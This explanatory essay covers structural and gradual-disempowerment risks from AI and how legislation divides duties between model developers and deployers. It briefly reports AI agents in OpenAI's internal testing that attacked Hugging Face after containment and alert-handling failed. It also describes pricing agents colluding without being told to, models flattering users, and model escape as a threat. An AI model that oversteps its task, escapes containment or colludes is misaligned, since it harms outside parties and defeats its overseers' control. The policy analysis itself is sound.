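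AI could put similar pressure on countries with nuclear weapons. A country feels fairly safe from a surprise attack as long as it can hide enough missiles to strike back. If a rival uses AI to find those missiles, the country may feel it has to fire early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI weapons. A developer could hardly remove this danger through training, because the model would only be analysing surveillance data well.

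Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify a structural risk by asking what would have changed if one person or company had behaved better. Better behaviour would often have prevented a misuse or an accident, but it leaves a structural risk about the same because everyone else is still under the same pressure. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

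Competition can also cause what looks like an ordinary technical failure. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Uber's engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

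A developer under the same pressures as Uber's engineers may cut safety training short or weaken a filter that annoys customers. The amount of safety work that goes into a model therefore depends partly on pressures that no change to the model can relieve. Meadows would have looked for the remedy in the industry's rules and goals.

### Small harms that weaken a society

Kasirzadeh (2025) is concerned that minor harms could add up to a catastrophe, a danger she calls accumulative risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her scenario, in which AI contributes to manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. Each of these is less severe than the sudden disasters that other researchers fear, but together they wear down a country's economic and political systems until those systems can't recover from a shock they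 would once have survived.

An invented example shows why this is easy to underestimate. Suppose a country has five independent safeguards against a banking panic, such as reliable news and a trusted central bank, and each fails one time in ten. All five fail together one time in 100,000. If years of small harms raise each failure rate to three in ten, that happens 243 times in 100,000. Someone who studied only one safeguard would see its failure rate triple and might not be very alarmed.

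A developer can reduce this kind of risk. If better training stopped models from spreading false reports, so that the news stayed as reliable as before, the figure would fall from 243 to 81. Protecting that one safeguard would cut the risk by two thirds, but the country would still be 81 times as likely to suffer a collapse as it was at the start.

A developer could also miss accumulative risk entirely by looking only for catastrophes with a single cause. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched covers events with at least 1,000 deaths, so a model that slightly weakened each of the five safeguards would pass. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work against gradual loss of control would have to happen downstream, on how societies adopt AI and whether people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

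### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. The argument has five steps:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in many of these roles.
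3. Organisations that use the substitute outcompete those that don't, so reluctant ones have to follow.
4. An organisation that no longer needs people has less reason to look after them. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less to fear from a general strike.
5. The losses reinforce one another. People with less income have less political influence, and a government that depends on them less does less to protect their income.

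If this goes on long enough, people can no longer reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

Countries that rely on oil or gas revenue provide some support for the fourth step. Their governments need less tax from citizens, and many allow citizens little say. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If institutions are strong beforehand, they can apparently keep serving people they no longer need as much, at least for some decades.

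*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems working alone. If members of these teams let the AI make value judgments for them, and the teams still outperform everyone else, a growing amount of important work will reflect values that nobody in particular holds.

### Can every system do its job and people still lose?

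The most disputed part of the argument is that good results for individual users can add up to a bad result for everyone. Suppose 100 companies sell mostly to one another's employees. Each could save $4 million a year by replacing its staff with AI. But people without jobs spend less, so each company that does this also costs the group $6 million in lost profit, or $60,000 per company.

Each company asks its AI adviser whether replacing the staff would raise profits. The adviser truthfully answers that it would, by $3.94 million. All 100 companies go ahead. Each saves $4 million and loses $6 million, so every company ends up $2 million worse off, and all the employees have lost their jobs.

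A single company can't prevent this by keeping its staff. If the other 99 replace theirs, it loses $5.94 million and saves nothing. Making one adviser more cautious therefore wouldn't help. A tax of $4 million on each company that replaced its staff would help, because it would remove the reason to replace them.

The example leaves out a lot. The employees might find other work, and the companies' owners might spend what they saved. But it shows that the step can fail even when every adviser is honest, competent and obedient.

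Defenders can reply that a better adviser would have warned each company that all of them would lose if they all went ahead, and would have suggested asking the government for a common rule. Training can make a model more likely to give such advice, but someone still has to act on it, and a company that waits for the others loses money in the meantime.

AI agents that deal directly with one another could cause similar trouble faster. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways this can go wrong: agents with the same goal fail to coordinate, agents with different goals conflict, or agents cooperate when people don't want them to. For example, two shops might each tell an agent to set prices to maximize profit. If each agent learns that cutting its price always leads the other to cut too, both may keep prices high without exchanging a message. A developer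 that tested either agent alone would find nothing wrong.

A developer can test many copies of such agents together and train them not to collude, but it needs its competitors' cooperation to do this with groups that include their agents.

### Would people really let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, makes several objections to Kulveit and colleagues. Even if nobody earns wages, some people will still own companies and other assets, and they will receive all income if AI systems earn none themselves. AI may produce most films and books, but people with money will still decide which ones to pay for. The leaders of a few powerful governments and companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control.

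The author therefore expects the process to leave a small group of people in charge. They guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. No data support that figure, but the objection is a good one. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why people who still have money, authority and good advice would let themselves lose all three.

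However, critics of acting at the model don't need to show that everyone loses. If a few thousand owners prosper while everybody else depends on their goodwill, most people have lost a great deal, even though no model has malfunctioned. The notes accept that this could happen through ordinary competition, without anyone plotting to seize power.

Whether it would be permanent depends more on politics than on economics. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which $60 goes to wages, and AI then raises output to $1,000 and eliminates wages. A 6% tax on the new output would replace all the lost wages. A society could easily afford that, but the people who needed the money would have to get a government to collect it after they had lost the bargaining power their labour gave them.

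Jedlička objects that people would fight back much earlier. In his view, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process. He borrows a metaphor from a book on the history of war, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, a society may turn against AI long before most jobs have disappeared.

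Large changes to people's working lives have rarely gone unopposed, which supports Jedlička's view. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, so opposition would have to succeed before AI had replaced many workers. He also thinks gradual scenarios underestimate the chance of major social conflict, which might do serious damage before AI did.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the loss of jobs to AI as a possible structural harm. By August 2026, an update to Stanford research by the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found no widespread displacement of workers. But it also found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

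AI may not have caused all of this gap. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. If this cutback is the main cause, the gap should shrink as companies start hiring again, and it should be small in AI-exposed jobs outside the technology industry. If AI is the main cause, the gap should persist in those jobs and widen as models improve.

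If AI is reducing the hiring of junior programmers, the models needn't be defective. A company may hire fewer juniors precisely because its model writes good code. Each company can also save money by leaving others to train beginners, but if most of them do, there will be too few experienced programmers in ten years, including people who can tell when an AI system has made a mistake. An AI developer can't fix this by adjusting its model, but governments could respond, for example by subsidising apprenticeships.

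### What safety researchers concede

Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), divides severe risks from highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This definition is close to that of Zwetsloot and Dafoe, and Allan Dafoe is an author of both works.

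Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their plan because, they explain, such risks are much harder for a developer to address and often require new norms or institutions. They also call technical work only half of the picture and warn that competition could lead companies to lower their safety standards.

The decision is reasonable for a technical research plan, but it understates what a developer can do. Google can't create an institution by itself, but it can support or oppose a law, share safety methods with rivals and decide how fast to release its own products. Those choices are part of the competition that produces structural risks.

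Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a similar concession on behalf of a wider group in *Singapore Consensus*. Their paper came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They call technical solutions for general-purpose AI "necessary" but "not sufficient" for overall safety. The paper excludes research on policy, so it covers little of what else is needed. It is evidence of what many researchers believe, not of whether they are right. Still, critics can't fairly accuse these researchers of thinking that safe models are enough to make society safe.

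Both papers give some space to societal adaptation, which means changing society so that widely available AI does less harm. Song and colleagues include research on strengthening economic and security systems. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to repair flaws in critical infrastructure quickly, so that an attacker with a capable model finds less to exploit.

Adaptation can be simple. If criminals use AI to imitate a customer's voice, a bank can hang up and call the customer back on a known number. This works against every model, including open-weight ones that no developer controls, and against human impersonators. But every bank has to do it, and customers stay at risk until their own bank does. Adapting to the loss of millions of jobs would be far slower, since it might require new taxes, new kinds of training and several elections.

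Shah and colleagues also explain how technical work could help governments. A law might one day require that models never manipulate voters. Nobody can write down exactly what counts as manipulation, so developers could comply only if they knew how to train models to follow vague standards. Alignment research might teach them how. Work on the model can therefore make a social remedy possible without providing the remedy itself.

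### Dependence on AI in ordinary conversations

Defenders can reply more directly that a model's behaviour affects whether people go on thinking and deciding for themselves. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, studied this in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values.

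Because a conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms. They used Anthropic's Clio tool and had Claude models rate each conversation. Anthropic published the rate for distorted beliefs in its summary, and The Decoder reported the other two rates.

| Severe potential for | Example | Share of conversations | Number in 100 million |
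|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that the user is the victim of a conspiracy | 1 in 1,300 | About 77,000 |
| Borrowed value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | About 48,000 |
| Borrowed decisions | The user lets Claude make decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | About 17,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Rates also differed by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

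Some people had already come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have done something they regretted, such as sending a personal message Claude had written and then feeling it wasn't really from them. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are higher, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never come back to say so.

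The ratings are only roughly accurate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had just four levels, so a "moderate" case could count as a match for a "severe" one. The study also covers only one company's consumer product.

The paper found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. A developer that trains on such ratings may therefore make its model worse for people, much as OpenAI did when it updated GPT-4o. Even a system trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. This is a strong case for acting at the model, because only the developer can change what it rewards in training, and one change would reach all its users.

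Competition limits what one company can do alone. If people like being told they are right, a developer whose model disagrees with them may lose them to a rival. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* presents a similar scenario as the most plausible form of the danger. In it, companies sell AI that flatters and subtly manipulates people, customers prefer it to truthful AI, and the few who object gradually lose influence. Better training could prevent this only if most leading companies adopted it.

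Someone who thinks entirely for herself can still lose her job and her political influence. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the disempowerment they measured is less permanent and pervasive than the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A model's behaviour may matter more directly when someone tries to seize power. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs officials and soldiers to obey, and some of them may refuse. If AI agents do their jobs instead, it matters a lot whether developers have trained the agents to refuse too. But this protection would last only while someone independent of the ruler controlled the training. With a copy of the weights, the ruler's own engineers could remove the refusals.

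### Slowing down the leading companies

Another reply is that society has trouble adapting because AI improves so fast, and a few companies largely determine the speed. Suppose AI takes over 20% of a country's jobs, and 4% of the workforce can retrain and find new work each year. If the change takes five years, retraining keeps up, but if it takes two, 12% of the workforce is unemployed at the end. Slower progress would make the transition much less painful even if AI eventually took over just as many jobs.

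On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

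Pacing AI development would act earlier than any change to a model's weights, and it assumes there are few leading developers. It could reduce structural harms that filters and refusals can't address. But it is vulnerable to the competition it is meant to restrain, because each company gains by continuing while the others wait. Anthropic committed on its own only to using outside evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. Evaluators may find dangers sooner, but they slow development only if a company acts on their findings.

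A slowdown in training also wouldn't stop businesses from using existing models more widely. The bank could still replace its junior staff with agents it already has. If the leading companies paused while developers of open-weight models carried on, users would have at most a few more months to adapt, and the companies that paused would have less influence over what came next.

### If the model is misaligned, do other remedies still work?

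Taxes, courts and elections can protect people from structural harm only while AI systems, and the people who run them, comply. Defenders therefore argue that alignment has to come first. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) develops this point with a mathematical model of humans and AI that depend on each other. In this model, institutions can protect people as long as the penalty for defying them is large compared with what an AI can produce. As the AI becomes more productive, the same penalty matters less.

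A law might still protect people after they had lost all such leverage, but someone would have to enforce it. If another AI enforced it, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. Otherwise, the constraint would have to be built into the AI the law was meant to restrain, which is a form of alignment. So even someone who expects institutions to provide most of the protection may need developers to make the model safe first.

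The argument applies to AI far more powerful than today's. For now, people have plenty of leverage. OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and people can pass tax or labour laws without first solving alignment.

Timing is another argument for putting the model first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people can study a gradual harm as it develops and respond with better tools, whereas a takeover by misaligned AI might leave no time. If researchers can work on only one problem this year, that is a reason to choose preventing misalignment. But most of the people who could work on taxes, apprenticeships or competition law aren't alignment researchers, so a government can address both problems at once. It also has a reason to start early, because workers can press for such laws most effectively while employers still need their labour.

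## How have laws divided duties between developers and deployers?

Legislators have had to decide which duties fall on developers and which on deployers. The fate of those duties offers some evidence of which layer a government can regulate, but the evidence is imperfect because a law can fail through lobbying or bad drafting regardless of whom it covers.

### How Europe came to regulate models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the draft banned some practices and set strict requirements for high-risk systems and few for the rest. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk because of its purpose, whichever model it ran on. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* describes the Act as essentially a product safety law. That approach works for a product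 with one purpose, because somebody can assess the risks of that purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess.

In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the Future of Life Institute says that it and others warned of this gap in August 2021, and that ChatGPT later made the gap politically impossible to ignore. The institute campaigned for the change, so it has an interest in this account, but the law firm CMS gives a similar one in *General purpose AI models and measures in support of innovation* (2024). Lawmakers had started close to the critics' position and found that it didn't cover everything, so the final Act, adopted in 2024, kept the duties attached to uses and added duties for model developers.

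A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may become the provider of a new one, but Teichmann notes that the Act does not make clear how much the company must change the model for this to happen. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model to give legal advice may therefore not know which duties it has.

### Why the rules on uses came later

The duties on model developers began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the Commission couldn't investigate or fine anyone for breaking them (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion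 could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

The EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which were due next. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the original and new dates.

| High-risk use | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, law enforcement and similar areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

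The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, gives the official reasons. The technical standards on how to comply were late, as was other guidance. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities to supervise the rules. Compliance had proved more burdensome than expected, and keeping the original date risked raising the cost further.

Supervising model developers avoided some of these problems. The Commission's AI Office is their only supervisor, so the Commission didn't have to wait for 27 governments. Developers could also show that they complied by signing a code of practice or in some other way, while the standards for high-risk systems were still missing. A regulator can work out such a code much more easily with a few dozen companies than with every employer, bank and school. These advantages of acting upstream come from the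 small number of developers.

But the upstream duties were also lighter. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the basic ones as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. The maker of a high-risk system will have to manage its risks, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it meets the rules before selling it. Comparing the dates therefore means comparing light duties on a few companies with heavy duties on many.

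### A ban that covers both layers

The law that postponed the high-risk rules also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the law entered into force. It covers deployers as well as providers, so a rule for deployers can start quickly if it is narrow enough to follow without a technical standard.

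William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a deployer breaks the law by using a system to make the forbidden material, while a provider breaks it by selling a system intended for that purpose. A provider also breaks the law if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A provider doesn't break the law merely because its system could produce the material.

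The law's examples of safeguards include changes to the model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. They also include filters, usage restrictions and ways to report abuse, which work outside the weights. The provider can choose among them, as long as the combination reliably prevents the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew intimate images from their list of exceptions because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. The EU requires providers of systems intended to make such images to distribute them with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. This requires information from outside the model, as the critics would expect. Providers of other image generators must prevent the output, which is closer to the defenders' approach.

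The ban is weaker for open-weight models. If people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it released the system. This duty may require very little for copies that people have already downloaded.

### What European enforcement has shown

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, also received questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the Office was very cooperative before August and now expects companies to have prepared.

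The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues found that these companies had no automatic way to report a shared fault to the model's developer. The new channel for them could help, because reports from many companies would reach one regulator that can look for a common cause.

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new enforcement powers began. If 30 developers needed attention, that would be little more than one person each. A unit that small could hardly supervise all the employers and hospitals that use AI, which also shows why governments find it attractive to regulate model developers.

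The Office's known action against model providers has so far consisted mainly of asking them questions. The answers can show whether a company has the required documents, but not whether its models cause less harm. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, thought the Act could become a global benchmark, but only if enforcement was effective. The best evidence of effective enforcement would be a case where the Office ordered a correction to a model and someone then measured whether harm fell in the products that used it.

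Regulators have used other laws to act closer to where harm reaches people. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, seven months before it could enforce the AI Act's duties on model developers.

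On the day the image ban began, the Commission also questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs. It asked how they stop users from downloading illegal apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). These companies are well downstream of the models, but there are few of them and many apps reach the public through them. A regulator can therefore affect many products through them, as it can through model developers.

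### California's two laws

California had an unusually explicit argument over which layer to regulate. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It would have required their developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take care led to such harm.

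Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it took no account of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. He also objected that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous, a criticism that would apply to any rule based on model size.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and also applies regardless of where a system is deployed. Most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report on new models, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Unlike SB 1047, it has no general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe. Newsom's decision therefore seems to have depended more on how much the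 law required than on whether it regulated models or their uses.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has passed a law on audits. An audit can establish whether a company followed its safety plan, which outsiders can't learn by reading the plan, but following a plan doesn't mean the plan is good.

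Bills that place light duties on developers can still fail. Utah's HB 286 had the same computing threshold and similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

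### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado tried in a 2024 law to regulate decisions about who got a job, a loan, housing or medical care when AI played a substantial part in them. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to assess the effects of the systems they used.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over the original law. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The legislature had already delayed the original law, which never took effect, so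 nobody knows whether it would have reduced discrimination.

Light rules on uses have survived, as well as rules on developers. Colorado's replacement law is one example. Another is the EU's duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which began on schedule in August 2026. More than 180 organisations had already signed a related code on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

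| | Duties mainly on developers | Duties mainly on uses |
|---|---|---|
| Light | SB 53 is in force; RAISE starts in January 2027; Utah's bill failed | EU notices are in force; Colorado adopted its new law |
| Demanding | The governor vetoed SB 1047 | The EU postponed its high-risk rules; Colorado replaced its original law |

In these cases, how demanding a law is predicts what happens to it better than whether it covers developers or deployers. The cases are too few to prove much, and they aren't independent, because legislators copy one another and face the same lobbyists. The main exception is the EU's duty on developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which is demanding but in force. If the AI Office can make companies comply, the case that developers are easier to govern will become much stronger.

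### Which government gets which layer?

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety, and the dispute there is largely over whether federal rules should override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

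The same two representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the bill, states could no longer put new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and enforce their general laws. The federal government would thus take over much of the regulation of developers and leave most of the regulation of deployers and users to the states.

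This division makes some sense because a model is the same in Ohio and Oregon, while states already oversee many of the schools, insurers and hospitals that use it. Fiefia defends a similar split in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states and catastrophic risks to the federal government. He opposes a three-year override, however, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

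In November Trahan proposed turning the federal override of state laws into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) presents this as a setback for technology companies that want one national standard. Their trade group, CCIA, estimates that overriding state laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. That includes about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions.

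Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. That work happens inside the developer, before there is a product for a deployer to use.

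### Regulate the use

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argues against rules on how developers build models. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts a person with a hammer, but it has no special rules for making hammers. Governments likewise did not regulate the internet's basic protocols and held people responsible for how they used them.

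Perault's best argument is that complicated rules burden start-ups more than large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to them. Rules on model training also don't change whether a fraudster is liable, so Perault would spend more on enforcing laws that already cover fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices, and would train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI.

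Colorado and the EU tried to make deployers take precautions before anyone was hurt, whereas Perault mostly wants the law enforced against those who cause harm. The trouble with the first approach is therefore not evidence against his, and may even support it, since enforcing an existing fraud law requires no new standards.

But punishment works poorly when the offender is in another country or can't pay for the damage. It also requires an offender, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Unlike a hammer, an AI agent given an impossible job can do harm that its owner never asked for. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from fewer duties. Its concern about small companies may still be right, but it is a reason to exempt them, and SB 53 already exempts them from most of its requirements.

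### Regulate the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large developers as organisations. It could, for example, cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development in general-purpose AI. The paper doesn't settle what these companies should have to do, which could range from disclosure to oversight as close as that of nuclear power plants.

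One reason is that it is hard to say how much computation went into a model. Developers use older models to write training data for new ones, restart failed runs and abandon experiments, and lawmakers have to decide which of this work counts. Companies can also get better answers from a small model by letting it compute for longer before it responds. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

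A law on models also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a duty to report each new one could require a report after every small change, or none after a large one. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or using.

Some dangers come from a company's conduct rather than its model. A company might let a rival state steal its training methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A year after the paper, OpenAI's containment and its response to alerts contributed to the July attack on Hugging Face. A rule that considered only the model's properties would have missed both.

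Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with the critics that safety often depends on the systems and processes around the model. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write. Yet they put the duties on the developer, because it controls many of those systems. They consider rules on how models are used a poor way to deal with misalignment, because users can't detect it and may be its victims.

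They also argue that rules on uses can burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs. On their reading, a business might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A more carefully written law could avoid this, so the example is stronger evidence against the bill than against rules on uses in general.

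The main difficulty with spending thresholds is that a company can be dangerous without being large. If a company that spends $300 million a year can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which is downstream work. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in banking and labour law.

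### Test before release

About a month after the US government forced Fable 5 offline, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test leading models before release. He modelled it on Finra, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but most of its board would be independent experts. At first, the companies would submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea.

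Such a body could give companies a published test and an orderly way to fix flaws found later, both of which they lacked in June. But Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, notes that similar international bodies worked because members faced real consequences for not complying. While submission is voluntary, he says, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis also doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models.

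Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted an agency with legal power to block unsafe models. In the autumn, the company gave members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Registered outside evaluators would regularly review each company and its models, and would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about any imminent danger listed in the bill.

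The power to block a model would be narrow. The government would have to foresee that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would soon cause either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

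If a model helped criminals commit 100,000 frauds of $20,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but the government couldn't use this power against the model because fraud isn't on the list. The bill leaves such harm to other laws and to downstream defences. Its limits would probably also have prevented the June order, at least on the public evidence, because Anthropic had shown that other models could find the same flaws.

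That clearly benefits Anthropic. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which would spare the company from following several sets of rules. But Anthropic would have to let in evaluators who must report what it might prefer to keep quiet. Google DeepMind's interests are similarly mixed, because a body that can delay its releases can also certify them as safe. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would be a "prestige kind of asset".

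Both proposals are weak against accidents during training or internal testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A review 30 days before release comes too late for these. Anthropic's evaluators would visit regularly, so they might notice poor containment earlier. But they could report it as an imminent danger only if they recognised what they were seeing, which OpenAI's own staff failed to do in July.
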